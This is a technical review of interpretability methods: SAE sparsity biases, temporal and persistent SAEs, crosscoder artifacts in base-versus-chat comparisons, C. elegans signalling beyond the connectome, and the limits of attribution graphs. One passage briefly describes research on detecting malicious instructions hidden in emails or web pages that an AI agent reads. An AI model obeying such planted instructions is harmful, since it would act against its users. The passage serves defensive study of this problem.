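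Suppose the seven days are evenly spaced around a circle of radius 1. Four latents that point up, down, left and right can reconstruct every day exactly, with no more than two active at once. Their average L1 penalty is 1.27. Seven latents that each point at one day also reconstruct the days exactly, with a penalty of 1. The penalty therefore favours seven separate latents, none of which shows by itself that the days form a cycle.

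Bhalla and colleagues distinguish three outcomes:

- **Capture:** a small, fixed group of latents describes the whole curve.
- **Shattering:** each latent covers a different part of the curve.
- **Dilution:** many latents overlap, and no small group accounts for the curve.

They first trained TopK SAEs on artificial mixtures of 48 shapes, including circles, spheres and spirals. The SAEs captured the shapes best when about four latents could be active at once. A lower limit led to shattering and a higher one to dilution.

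They then trained SAEs of five designs on Llama's activations and kept only those that explained more than 85% of the variation. Each of these SAEs used many more latents to describe a curve than the number of dimensions the curve occupied, which puts them in the dilution group. On the curve for years, some latents responded to the last digit, becoming active every ten years, while others carried information about the decade.

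Bhalla and colleagues do not see this as a reason to reject SAEs. An SAE that reconstructs activations well must preserve the curve in its code, so the difficulty is finding which latents belong together. They also argue that curves could explain some known weaknesses of SAEs. Two training runs can divide the same curve at different points and so produce different latents. Strengthening one latent can push the activations off the curve, which may be why steering a model this way often works poorly.

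To find related latents, they recorded which ones were on or off for each input and fitted an Ising model, a physics model of how pairs of switches influence each other. Latents that describe a curve together tend to be on at the same time, while latents that cover different parts of it tend to exclude each other. Either pattern gives a strong link. In a test on colours, days and temperatures, grouping latents by these links gave the correct groups, but grouping them by the similarity of their directions did not.

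The method also found a previously unlabelled group related to uncertainty and measurement error in scientific text. But Bhalla and colleagues call such grouping unreliable, partly because some latents respond to several concepts at once. SAE latents can thus have the same mixed selectivity that made single neurons hard to interpret.

### Working with a known bias

SAEs have found many concepts that people recognise. Hindupur and colleagues list language-model latents for the Golden Gate Bridge, Hebrew script and flattering phrases, and protein-model latents that correspond to binding sites. Dorrell writes in the conference abstract that "SAEs do learn interpretable features", and cites work in which researchers used latents to control a model's output. These successes show that SAEs can find real structure, but give little indication of how much SAEs miss. Hindupur and colleagues also cite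 studies in which prompting the model gave better control than SAE latents did.

Researchers who know a design's bias can choose another design. Allowing negative latents removes the opposite pairs, and SpaDE can isolate concepts that have no flat boundary. But fixing one bias can leave others. Matryoshka SAEs, which are meant to keep broad concepts alongside narrow ones, were among the five designs that diluted the curves in Llama.

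Choosing a suitable design also requires some knowledge of how the network arranges its concepts, which is often what researchers want to learn from the SAE. Hindupur and colleagues suggest using extra information, such as word order or similarities between layers, as temporal SAEs and crosscoders already do. Researchers can also apply the earlier test for blind spots by training a second design on the same activations and comparing the latents.

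## Errors from sparsity priors over time and between two models

The sparse autoencoders (SAEs) described so far treat every activation as a separate example. But a language model processes text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), and its activation at each token depends on the tokens before it. Researchers also train sparse dictionaries on two models at once to find out what further training changed. In both settings, researchers traced an error to one term in the training loss and replaced that term.

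### What a token-by-token penalty assumes

An SAE's training cost is a sum over tokens:

cost = (error₁ + λ · penalty₁) + (error₂ + λ · penalty₂) + …

Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Priors in Time*, used Bayes' rule to work out what this sum assumes. Minimising an error plus a penalty amounts to finding the most probable code, if each code z has a prior probability proportional to e^(−λ · penalty). Over a whole text the penalties add up, so the probabilities multiply:

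P(z₁, z₂, …) ∝ e^(−λ · penalty₁) · e^(−λ · penalty₂) · …

Because each token has its own factor, the codes are independent under the prior. All the factors have the same form, so the expected number of active latents is also the same at every position. The result covers the ReLU, JumpReLU, TopK and BatchTopK designs.

For example, suppose ten tokens in a row come from a passage about a storm. If one "storm" latent is active at strength 1 on all ten, the L1 penalty is 10. The penalty is also 10 if ten unrelated latents are each active at strength 1 on a different token. The penalty therefore doesn't favor the steady latent over the ten brief ones, but a latent can still stay active for a long stretch if the activations keep pointing in its direction.

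### How activations change along a text

Lubana and colleagues compared these assumptions with activations from Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. They measured dimension as one divided by the average squared cosine similarity between activations at the same position in different texts. This measure equals k if the activations spread evenly over k perpendicular directions. It rose steadily with position in the text, but stayed nearly constant when they shuffled the positions within each text.

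The measure doesn't quite show their conclusion that later activations need more concepts to explain them. Suppose every activation contained exactly one concept, drawn from ten possibilities near the start of a text and a hundred later on. The measure would rise from 10 to 100, although one active latent would still be enough for each token.

The evidence against independence is stronger. A weighted sum of the previous 500 activations could express up to 80% of the variance of the current one. But 500 unrelated activations would capture about 22% by chance if Gemma's activations, which have 2,304 dimensions, pointed equally in all directions. The weights were also fitted to the current activation, so the previous activations may predict less than 80% of its variance in advance.

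### How a small budget separates neighbouring points

Lubana and colleagues also proved that an SAE must give some neighbouring points different codes if it reconstructs activations well but uses fewer latents at a time than there are directions in which the activations vary locally.

Suppose activations vary in angle and length within a plane, and an SAE with latents at 0°, 10°, 20° and so on can use only one latent per activation. It assigns an activation at 44° to the latent at 40°, and one at 46° to the latent at 50°. The two activations have a cosine similarity of 0.999, but their codes share no latent. The reconstruction error is about 0.5% of the squared length in both cases, so measuring it would not reveal the abrupt change in the code. If the SAE could use two latents at once, the ones at 0° and 90° could reconstruct both activations exactly, and for activations of length 1 the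 codes would be nearly identical: (0.72, 0.69) and (0.69, 0.72).

This is the same shattering that Bhalla and colleagues described for curves. In a text, the codes can jump from one token to the next while the underlying activation changes only slightly.

### Separating the predictable from the new

Lubana and colleagues therefore proposed Temporal Feature Analysis, which splits each activation into two parts:

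activation = predictable part + novel part

An attention layer builds the predictable part by combining earlier activations. The current activation helps determine which earlier ones are combined, so the predictable part is not a forecast from the past alone. An ordinary TopK or BatchTopK encoder then encodes the remainder, the novel part. The sparsity constraint applies only to the novel part, so the predictable part can use many latents at once.

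The new method reconstructed Gemma's activations about as well as BatchTopK, a standard SAE, but the codes the two methods produced differed much more. The new method explained 73% of the variance on stories, 79% on web text and 75% on computer code, compared with 72%, 79% and 75% for BatchTopK.

The researchers had GPT-5 write 50 stories with clearly separated events. In the predictable part, tokens from the same event had much more similar codes than tokens from different events. Standard SAE codes were generally dissimilar even within an event, and in another set of stories they tended to group tokens of the same word, such as "and". Still, the SAE codes kept some of the slow structure. On a similarity scale from 0 to 1, they scored about 0.36 against the slowly changing part of the activations and 0.54 against the fast part, while the predictable part scored 0.75 and 0.18.

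**Garden-path sentences** mislead readers at first. In "The old man the boat", "man" is a verb, and "the old" are the people who crew the boat. Clusters of SAE codes matched the misleading reading, while clusters of predictable codes matched the correct one. The researchers then compared 50 such sentences with 50 unambiguous versions, such as "The sailors man the boat". In SAEs, the similarities between the codes for subject, verb and object differed greatly between the two kinds of sentence, but in the predictable part they hardly differed. Lubana and colleagues took this as a sign that the predictable part keeps both readings available until the object shows which is correct. However, a code that simply changes little from word to word could give the same result.

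In a two-dimensional map of 1,000 conversations, only the predictable part both clearly separated the user's words from the assistant's and progressed smoothly from early to late tokens. Its path through a conversation was also much straighter, with a tortuosity (a measure of how much a path winds) of about 2, compared with 25 to 30 for standard SAEs. These activations came from the chat version of Gemma, although the researchers had trained the method only on the base version.

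Some of this smoothness comes from the method's design, because the predictable code is a weighted average over earlier tokens, and such averages tend to change slowly whatever the text. An experiment that changed the model's activations provides better evidence. The researchers assigned words such as "apple" and "car" to the nodes of a small graph and gave Gemma a random walk along it. After enough steps, the model began to predict words that were neighbours in the graph. The predictable code reproduced the graph's shape, while SAE codes did so only partly. The researchers also used the predictable code to replace the last word's representation with another node's. The model's predictions changed as the graph implied for four of the nine nodes. Edits based on the other codes did not have this effect.

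Temporal Feature Analysis still assumes independence, but only for the novel part. Lubana and colleagues concede that this assumption may be false, and it would be if surprising words tended to cluster. The single attention layer may also limit which links to earlier tokens the method can find. The method worked best in middle layers. About 81% of the way through Llama 3.1 8B, the novel part took over much of the reconstruction. The researchers suggest that ordinary SAEs may suit deep layers better, because the model may have discarded context it doesn't need to predict the next token.

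### A separate timescale for each latent

Other fixes make different assumptions about time. *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reserves some latents for high-level concepts and trains them to activate with similar strength on adjacent tokens. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) objects that conceptual latents often activate at scattered positions, and instead trains an SAE on the average activation over a span of text. *Beyond Token Scale* (2026) points out that Temporal SAEs still learn to reproduce each token's activation individually.

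Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, object that Temporal SAEs and Temporal Feature Analysis both decide in advance which part of the code will carry context. Their own method learns a persistence coefficient, r, for each latent:

state now = r · previous state + (1 − r) · new activation

The decoder reconstructs the model's activation from these states. Without new input, a state keeps 35% of its value after ten tokens if r = 0.9, but only 10% after one token if r = 0.1. In Pythia 160M, a small language model, the median coefficient was about 0.14, so most latents faded almost immediately, but a small group lasted much longer. Starting the coefficients at 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9 led to almost the same distribution after training, which suggests that the distribution reflects the data.

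The slowest latents carried information about the topic. The researchers joined passages from exams in different subjects and trained a simple classifier to identify the current subject. Choosing latents by persistence alone worked nearly as well as choosing them using subject labels. In another test, the researchers gave Gemma records of an AI agent at work, some containing a malicious instruction hidden in an email or web page. For up to 350 tokens after the instruction, the slow latents retained a clearer sign of it than the other codes did. Shifting Gemma's activations along directions built from these latents also changed its judgement of whether an attack had occurred.

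As with Temporal Feature Analysis, the method itself produces much of the smoothness. Before the formula averaged the slow latents' activations over time, they were less smooth than those of ordinary SAEs.

Luo and colleagues also report a result that may help explain why reconstruction scores don't reveal the problem with the independence assumption. When they let an ordinary SAE also use its latents from the previous token, its remaining error fell by less than 1%. A language model has already included the relevant context in each activation, so an SAE can reconstruct that context one token at a time without showing that it is the same context throughout.

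The two research groups disagree about how well Temporal Feature Analysis reconstructs activations. In Luo and colleagues' tests on Gemma, it explained 62% of the variance, compared with 73% for both Persistent SAEs and BatchTopK. The Temporal Feature Analysis code had about 3,700 non-zero entries per token. When the decoder was limited to the 20 largest, the variance explained fell to 29%, while Persistent SAEs still explained 69%. This limit puts Temporal Feature Analysis at a disadvantage because one part of its code is dense by design, but the result shows that the method's accuracy depends on giving up much of the sparsity.

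Persistent SAEs assume that each latent fades at a fixed rate and that no latent's state directly affects another's. But a quotation stays open until the closing mark, then ends immediately. A slowly fading latent for "inside a quotation" would weaken during a long quotation unless new activations renewed it, and would stay partly active after the quotation ended.

### Comparing a base model with its chat version

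The independence assumption can hide continuity in the activations. When researchers compare two models, a sparsity penalty can cause the opposite error, leading them to find a difference that does not exist.

Developers usually make a chat model by taking a base model, which they have trained to continue text, and training it further on conversations. To find out what this changes, Jack Lindsey and colleagues introduced the crosscoder in 2024. It learns one dictionary from both models' activations on the same text. Each latent has a single strength, f, but a separate direction in each model:

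base activation ≈ f₁ · b₁ + f₂ · b₂ + …

chat activation ≈ f₁ · c₁ + f₂ · c₂ + …

The L1 version minimises

cost = error in base + error in chat + μ · [f₁ · (‖b₁‖ + ‖c₁‖) + f₂ · (‖b₂‖ + ‖c₂‖) + …]

where ‖b‖ is the length of b. If b shrinks to zero while c does not, the latent seems to represent a concept that only the chat model has. Researchers measure this with a score:

score = ½ · [1 + (‖c‖ − ‖b‖) / (the larger of ‖b‖ and ‖c‖)]

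A score of 0.5 means the two lengths are equal, and a latent with a score of 0.9 or more counts as chat-only. The penalty adds the two lengths separately to help the unused direction of a truly exclusive latent shrink to zero. But in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) showed two ways this penalty can also make shared concepts look exclusive.

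### Complete shrinkage

In complete shrinkage, the penalty removes a latent's base direction because the concept is weaker in the base model. For a simple case, take one latent that always has strength 1 when active, and a concept that points in the same direction in both models. If the concept's true size in a model is s and the crosscoder learns a direction of length w, that model adds

½ · (s − w)² + μ · w

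to the cost. The best length is s − μ, or zero if s is smaller than μ. The table uses μ = 0.3 and a concept of size 1 in the chat model.

| True size in base | Learned length in base | Learned length in chat | Score from true sizes | Score from learned lengths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.55 | 0.57 |
| 0.25 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.88 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.7 | 1 | 1 |

The crosscoder gives the same result whether the base model has the concept at a quarter of the strength or lacks it. As with the fixed penalties described earlier, more data would not help.

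### Latent decoupling

In latent decoupling, the crosscoder uses two separate latents for a concept that both models have. Suppose the concept has size 1 in both. One shared latent has a penalty of μ · (1 + 1), or 2μ. A base-only latent and a chat-only latent that are active together have a penalty of μ · (1 + 0) + μ · (0 + 1), which is also 2μ. Both versions reconstruct the activations equally well, so the training loss is the same for the correct shared latent and the incorrect pair.

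A limited dictionary can even favour an inaccurate description. If the base and chat models use a concept in some of the same contexts, but each also uses it in contexts where the other does not, an accurate description needs three latents: one shared and one specific to each model. Two latents, one for each model, achieve the same loss and free the third for something else.

Minder and colleagues found 109 pairs of base-only and chat-only latents with nearly the same direction. Some pairs were often active together, as decoupling predicts. But about 60% were mainly active in different contexts, so some of these probably reflect a real difference in how the two models use the same concept.

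### Testing the chat-only latents

Minder and colleagues developed latent scaling to detect both errors. It finds the multiple of a latent's chat direction that best fits the base model's activations when the latent is active. It does the same for the chat model and divides the first multiple by the second. A ratio near 0 means the concept is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means both models have it equally.

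This test can distinguish the two errors when it is applied to different parts of the activations. After complete shrinkage, the concept remains in the part of the base activation that the crosscoder fails to reconstruct, whereas after decoupling it appears in the reconstruction, because another latent supplies it. In the middle row of the table above, the ratio for the unreconstructed part would be 0.25, the concept's true relative size.

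The researchers trained two crosscoders with 73,728 latents on the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B and its chat version. One used the L1 penalty and the other used BatchTopK, which has no penalty on length that could shrink a useful direction to zero. BatchTopK also counts a shared latent as one active latent and a decoupled pair as two, so it favours the shared latent.

| | L1 | BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|
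| Latents that look chat-only | 3,176 | 134 |
| Of these, false according to latent scaling | 2,132 | 1 |
| Latents with both ratios below 0.6 | 982 | 2,035 |
| Latents with both ratios below 0.4 | 201 | 979 |
| Latents with both ratios below 0.2 | 13 | 301 |

With the L1 penalty, about two-thirds of the apparently exclusive latents were false. The number that survived ranges from 982 at a threshold of 0.6 to 13 at 0.2. The researchers excluded a few dozen latents that gave negative multiples. The BatchTopK counts in the last three rows include latents that scored below 0.9 and so did not count as chat-only. When the researchers compared equal numbers of top-scoring latents from each crosscoder, BatchTopK still had more genuine ones at every threshold.

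Four other pairs of models gave similar results. The share of false latents ranged from 50% to 98% with L1 and from 0% to 13% with BatchTopK. In one pair, which differed by extra training in reasoning, 58 of the 59 latents that the L1 crosscoder attributed to that training were false.

Reconstruction would not have exposed the problem here either. On new text, the L1 crosscoder explained about 84% of the variance in Gemma's activations and the BatchTopK crosscoder about 88%. The two also captured the difference in the models' behaviour equally well. The researchers used all of each crosscoder's latents to make base activations more like chat activations, then ran the rest of the chat model on the result. With either crosscoder, this closed 59% of the gap between the predictions from unmodified base activations and the chat model's own predictions over whole responses, and 78% over roughly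 the first nine tokens.

The score identified the latents responsible better with BatchTopK than with L1. The researchers took the 3,176 highest-scoring latents from each crosscoder and compared the top half with the bottom half on those early tokens. With BatchTopK, the top half closed 50% of the gap and the bottom half 6%. With L1, the top half did no better than the bottom half. When the researchers ranked the L1 latents by latent scaling instead, the top half nearly matched BatchTopK's. The L1 crosscoder had therefore found real differences between the models, but its score could not separate them from the false ones.

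Many of the BatchTopK crosscoder's chat-only latents were easy to interpret. One responded to requests for harmful instructions, another to questions about the model's feelings, and another to false statements by the user. Strengthening the harmful-instructions latent on the prompt "How do I make cheese?" made the model begin its answer with a refusal. About 40% of the chat-only latents were active mainly on the markers that separate the user's turns from the model's.

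### What latent scaling and BatchTopK assume

Latent scaling tests for a concept in the base model along the concept's direction in the chat model. If chat training had moved the concept to a perpendicular direction, the method could wrongly classify it as new. This may be uncommon, since 90% of the shared latents in the L1 crosscoder had nearly the same direction in both models. In the BatchTopK crosscoder, however, only 61% did. Minder and colleagues also say that the crosscoder cannot distinguish a concept that chat training created from an older one that the chat model now uses in different contexts.

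BatchTopK is biased towards shared latents. If one latent reduces the error by 0.6 in each model and another reduces it by 1.0 in the chat model alone, BatchTopK ranks the shared latent higher because its total benefit is 1.2. It could therefore leave out a real but modest change from chat training in favor of a shared concept. The researchers tried a version that selected latents separately for each model, which removed this bias. This version produced more latents that looked chat-only, but more of them showed decoupling, and the number that passed latent scaling did not increase.

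## Channels left out of the model: wiring diagrams, neural recordings and attribution graphs

A sparsity penalty biases which of the possible latents a dictionary uses. An explanation method can also go wrong before that choice, because its list of possible parts and links is incomplete or its equations have the wrong form. The assumption of causal sufficiency rules out one omission, an unmeasured common cause. But a model can include every part of a system and still lack a channel through which those parts affect each other.

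The roundworm *C. elegans* allows a direct test. Its connectome, a map of the synapses through which neurons pass signals, is the most mature for any animal. Anyone who uses this map alone to work out how activity spreads assumes that signals travel only along the connections it shows.

### Signals that bypass the worm's wiring

For *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans* (2023), Randi, Sharma and colleagues engineered worms whose neurons switch on under purple light and glow more brightly when active. Every 30 seconds, they aimed a beam at a single neuron in an awake, immobilised worm and recorded how the other neurons in the head responded. Across 113 worms, they covered 23,433 pairs of neurons, about two-thirds of the possible pairs in the head.

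A pair counted as functionally connected only if the response was consistent across trials and worms, and 1,310 pairs (6%) passed. A pair had to pass a separate test to count as non-connected, and many pairs passed neither. Unlike a causal discovery method that relies on faithfulness, this procedure doesn't treat the lack of a clear response as evidence of no link.

A signal can reach a neuron through several others, so the researchers could not simply compare their results with a list of synapses. They built a simulation, taking the strength of each link from the connectome and using gene activity to determine whether the link excited or inhibited its target. They then stimulated each simulated neuron and let the signal spread along every path.

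Pairs with a large predicted response tended to have a larger measured one. But over all pairs, R² was below zero, which means guessing the average response for every pair would have been more accurate. Some neurons responded strongly where the simulation predicted almost nothing, and a large fraction of pairs with a direct synapse passed the test for no connection.

Wrong strengths or signs for the known links could have caused this even if no links were missing. For example, the neuron AFD has the machinery to inhibit its neighbour AIY with one chemical, but it excites AIY through others. The researchers therefore adjusted the strength and sign of every link to fit the measured responses, without adding new links. Agreement improved but was still poor, which suggests, though not conclusively, that links are missing. Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2022) explain in a preprint of the study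 that the fitting step treated the network as linear and at a steady state, so the same wiring with more realistic equations might have done better.

The researchers suspected a channel that doesn't require visible contact between neurons. Neurons release neuropeptides and some other signalling molecules from packets called dense-core vesicles, and these molecules can drift through the fluid between cells to any neuron with a suitable receptor. A mutation in the gene *unc-31* disrupts this release, so if the channel mattered, mutant worms should have fewer functional connections and their responses should match the wiring better. Recordings from 18 mutants confirmed both predictions, but the match was still poor, so this channel explains only part of the discrepancy. The worm's internal state, changes in synapses with experience and errors in the simulation could also contribute.

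The neuron RID is a clear example. It has only a few, weak outgoing synapses, and the simulation predicted that stimulating it would not affect the neuron types URX, ADL and AWB. All three responded strongly in normal worms, and their responses were weaker or absent in mutants. All three also have receptors for neuropeptides that RID produces. The shortest wired routes from RID to them depend on single contacts found in only one of four mapped worms.

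A wider search found 53 pairs of neurons that were functionally connected in normal worms and non-connected in mutants. Signals within these pairs travelled about as fast as in other pairs, although biologists usually associate neuropeptides with slower adjustments. The true number is probably higher, because the search excluded pairs that communicate through both synapses and drifting molecules. However, the count depends on the assumption that the mutation disrupts nothing else.

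The omission also matters when nobody is stimulating the worm. Measured responses predicted which neurons are active together in undisturbed worms better than the connectome or the simulation did. The prediction improved markedly when the researchers assumed that six neurons, chosen for how well they matched the same data, drive the activity. Measured responses were still better predictors than the connectome without that assumption.

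The stimulation method can miss effects too. It activates one neuron at a time, so it can't reveal effects that need two neurons to be activated together, and it detects inhibition only in neurons that are already active. The engineered worms also moved at less than a fifth of normal speed, so their signalling may differ from that of ordinary worms.

Biologists can try to add the missing channel to the map. *The neuropeptidergic connectome of C. elegans* (2023) combines anatomy, gene activity and biochemical tests of which molecules bind which receptors into a draft map of neuropeptide signalling. Stimulating neurons can then show which of the possible routes on such a map they actually use to communicate. The two methods agree about the neuron type AVD, which had been identified as a hub of this network from gene activity and appears often among the 53 pairs.

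### Different modules and hubs

Missing links can also change conclusions about how a whole nervous system is organised. In *Diverging Network Architecture of the C. elegans Connectome and Signaling Network*, Dvali, Seguin and colleagues (2025) divided the connectome and the measured signalling network into modules, groups of neurons with many links among themselves. The module boundaries differed between the two networks, except that the neurons of the pharynx, the worm's feeding organ, formed a separate module in both.

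The networks' "rich clubs", groups of highly connected neurons that are densely linked to each other, also had only one left–right pair of neurons in common, AVEL and AVER. A researcher looking for the most influential neurons would therefore mostly choose different ones using the connectome than using the signalling data.

Some of this divergence would appear even if the connectome were complete. In a chain A → B → C, the connectome contains two links, but stimulating A can also produce a response in C, which adds a third link to the signalling network. The comparison with simulated responses avoids this problem because the simulation includes indirect paths. Randi and colleagues also defend studying direct connections for questions about anatomy, development and gene activity.

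### False links in a complete recording

Most neuroscientists can't stimulate every neuron, so they often try to infer connections from recorded activity. Unrecorded neurons can create false links, as the hidden driver did for Granger causality, but Abhranil Das and Ila Fiete showed in 2020 that false links can appear even when every neuron is recorded. According to the Fiete Lab's *The causal inference trap and digging out with far-out-of-equilibrium sampling*, methods tend to infer too many connections in circuits with strong feedback when their model of the activity differs from the process that produced it.

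For example, suppose neuron C is at level 0, 1 or 2, each a third of the time. Neurons A and B have no link to each other, but both respond to C. Each outputs 1 when C is at level 2 and 0 otherwise, plus some noise of its own. An analyst records all three neurons and uses a linear model to predict B from A and C.

The best straight line through the responses to C passes through the wrong values:

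| Level of C | True average response of A and B | Straight-line prediction | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.17 | +0.17 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.33 | −0.33 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.83 | +0.17 |

The errors are the same for A and B, so the two neurons still correlate after the model has allowed for C. The model can then improve its prediction of B by giving A some weight, although the true weight is zero. The size of the false link depends on how much noise each neuron has:

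| Variance of each neuron's noise | Correlation between A and B | False weight from A to B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.31 | 0.10 |
| 0.05 | 0.82 | 0.53 |
| 0.005 | 0.98 | 0.92 |

C is the only reason A and B correlate, but a linear model can't fully represent its effect, so part of the correlation remains after the model accounts for C. More data would only make the analyst more confident in the false link between A and B. The problem grows with the correlation between neurons, so circuits with strong feedback, where many neurons rise and fall together, are especially difficult.

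A model with a separate response for each level of C would give A a weight of zero. Nobody knows the exact equations for a real brain, and the lab considers some mismatch inevitable.

Its proposed remedy is to suppress the circuit briefly with a simple, broad input, which pushes it far from its usual pattern of activity, and to record soon afterwards. In the example, suppression that kept C at level 0 or 1 would leave A and B varying only through their own noise, so they would no longer correlate and the linear model would correctly find no link between them. But the model would also miss C's real influence on both until C reached level 2 again, so the timing of the recording matters.

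In a circuit with feedback, early recordings probably also help because activity has had little time to spread along indirect routes. The lab says only that this approach could reduce the error. It is more practical than the worm experiments, which required researchers to control and track many individual neurons.

### Attribution graphs and fixed attention

Researchers can record every activation and read every weight in a language model, yet their explanations may still omit a channel. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) at the AI company Anthropic developed attribution graphs to show how a model produces its next token for a particular prompt. They studied a small 18-layer model and Claude 3.5 Haiku.

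Language models of this kind alternate between attention layers, which move information from one token to another, and MLP layers, which process the information at each token separately. The researchers replaced the MLP layers with a cross-layer transcoder, a sparse dictionary trained to predict the layers' outputs. Each of its latents takes input at one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer and all later ones. On prompts that the small model answered correctly but without high confidence, the modified model predicted the same next token as the original about half the time.

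To build a graph for one prompt, the researchers also fix the attention patterns (how much each token draws on each earlier one) at their values from the original run, and add an error node wherever the dictionary's output differs from the real MLP layer's. The adjusted replacement model then reproduces the original output exactly. These changes guarantee the match, so it does not show that the two models work in the same way.

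Attention is fixed so that the effects of latents can be added together. An arrow's strength is the source's activation multiplied by a fixed weight, and the total input to a latent is the sum of the strengths of its incoming arrows. But attention patterns depend on the text, and the graph has no arrows for that dependence.

For example, suppose a text mentions Aunt Sally and later stops just after a second "Aunt", and the model continues with "Sally". One attention head gives the earlier "Sally" a weight of 0.9, and at full weight the information there would add 10 to the score for the right answer. The graph therefore shows an arrow of 9 from the earlier "Sally" to the answer. If changing the first "Aunt" to "Doctor" would cut the attention weight to 0.2, the contribution would fall to 2. So 7 of the 9 points depend on the first "Aunt", but the graph has no arrow for its influence on attention.

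Ameisen and colleagues used this prompt to illustrate the limitation. The graph shows that the model outputs "Sally" because "Sally" appeared earlier, but not why the model attended to that word instead of another. Researchers had already explained this behaviour in smaller models as induction, in which attention heads find an earlier occurrence of the current word and copy what followed it.

The graph for a multiple-choice question has a similar gap. Asked when the Second World War ended, Claude chose option B, 1945. The graph traced the answer to the letter B in the list of options but didn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct. The researchers wrote that holding attention fixed made their graphs "essentially useless" in many cases. For their case studies, they chose prompts where attention was not the main part of the computation.

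They defend the method as a way to split a difficult problem in two, by first explaining what a model does with its attention patterns and then explaining the patterns. They also treat graphs as hypotheses and test them by changing latents in the original model, but they hold attention at its original values during these tests. A successful test therefore supports the arrows in the graph but doesn't show whether the graph is missing an influence through attention.

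### What error nodes and inactive latents leave out

The graph's other main omission is the part of an MLP layer's output that the dictionary doesn't account for, which the graph represents with error nodes. If a layer produces a signal of 10 and the dictionary accounts for 8, an error node supplies the remaining 2. Error nodes have arrows going to later parts of the graph but none coming in, so nobody can trace their contribution back to the prompt.

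Two scores measure how much of a graph depends on error nodes. Completeness is the share of input to the important nodes that doesn't come from error nodes. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that can be traced back to the prompt. If error nodes supply 20% of the input at each of three steps, completeness is 0.8, but only about half of the influence (0.8³) can be traced back to the prompt. One of the researchers' example graphs had a completeness of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61.

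Error nodes sometimes hide nearly everything researchers want to trace. When a user asked for malicious software in text with scrambled spelling and capitals, Claude refused. The researchers could not trace what triggered the refusal because almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes. In an August 2025 joint review by researchers from five organisations, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues reported that error nodes often prevented them from tracing important circuits.

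Attribution graphs also show only active latents, so by default they miss cases where the model's answer depends on a latent being inactive. Claude has latents for "can't answer" that familiar names suppress. It answers a question about the basketball player Michael Jordan partly because these latents are inactive, but they don't appear in the graph. The researchers found them by comparing the prompt with one about an invented person, Michael Batkin. To do this, they had to suspect in advance that the contrast between known and unknown names mattered.

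The dictionary's design can remove a mechanism from the graph even when there is little error. With a dictionary trained separately for each layer, latents for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforced each other over several layers. A cross-layer dictionary merged these repeated steps into latents at the first layer, which made the graph easier to read. If the original model uses the repeated exchange, the simpler graph describes the wrong mechanism.

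Tests on the original model provide some support for the graphs. The influence of one latent on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of removing the first latent. But when the researchers compared the effects of changes in the adjusted replacement model and in the original, the differences grew considerably over successive layers. They suspect one cause is a scaling step that the method also holds fixed.

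### Adding attention to the graph

Later in 2025, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, addressed the missing explanation of attention. Before a model turns attention scores into weights, each score depends on a pair of tokens: the one that receives information and the one that supplies it. If latents describe the activations at both tokens, the score splits into a sum of pairwise terms:

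score = Σ (strength of latent i at the receiver) · (strength of latent j at the supplier) · wᵢⱼ + terms for biases and errors

With 100 active latents at each token, a single head has 10,000 such terms for one pair of tokens, so the researchers look at the largest. They also calculate how much each head contributes to each arrow in the graph. To make this practical, they replaced the transcoder with sparse autoencoders at every layer, so effects that pass through MLP layers no longer add up exactly, and an arrow may describe only what happens near the original prompt.

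For the Aunt Sally text, the new method showed that some heads pass information from the first "Aunt" to "Sally", marking it as an aunt's name. At the second "Aunt", other heads attend to names in general and to the names of aunts or uncles in particular. When the researchers kept these heads from detecting the aunt-or-uncle signal at "Sally", the model predicted other common names for aunts.

They had to change between 3% and 10% of the model's heads to get this effect, but fewer than half as many were enough when they fixed the other heads' attention patterns. This suggests that some heads normally compensate for others, as the backup components described earlier do. An analysis that always fixed attention would miss this compensation.

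The method also found an unexpected way of checking facts. To decide whether a banana is yellow, Claude used one group of attention heads that responded when the colour and fruit matched, and another that responded when they didn't. It did not clearly seem to recall the banana's colour first and then compare it with the question. Replacing the signal for "yellow" with one for "red" at the input to the heads changed the answer from "Yes" to "No".

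In the multiple-choice example, heads gave higher attention scores to tokens with latents that marked an option as correct. Explaining this attention exposed another omission, because error nodes hid most of how the model had identified 1945 as correct. The method also explains individual attention scores but not how tokens compete when those scores are turned into weights. A head may attend to one token because something lowered another token's score, and researchers still have to look for such cases by hand.

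Other researchers have tried different approaches to attention:

- Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* describes a method from Fudan University that replaces attention layers with a sparse dictionary as well, so that attention gets its own nodes in the graph.
- *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) divides attention scores among identified components and measures how much of each score they leave unexplained.
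- *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* traces the signals that cause a head to attend to a token, without using a replacement model.
- *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) retrains the model to use less attention. In ten graphs, the retrained GPT-2 needed 16.1 times fewer pairs of tokens to account for 90% of the measured influence. This makes the new model easier to explain, but the original may work differently.

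Fixed attention is still common. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) uses it for language models, and *DifFRACT* (2026) uses it for an image generator. The *DifFRACT* graph also leaves out any effect that appears only in layers after the ones analysed. Progress on error nodes has been modest in at least one recent comparison. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) lets layers share a limit on the number of active latents. With the same total limit, this raised the replacement score by 0.04 and completeness by 0.008 over a version with a separate limit for each layer.

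### How the omissions came to light

In the worm, stimulation revealed the missing channel because signals could take any route, including those absent from the connectome. Some responses had no adequate wired path, which showed that a channel was missing, and the mutants helped to identify it. Das and Fiete could recognise false links because they had built the simulated circuits and so knew the true connections. In a recording from a real brain, researchers could mistake the same links for real connections.

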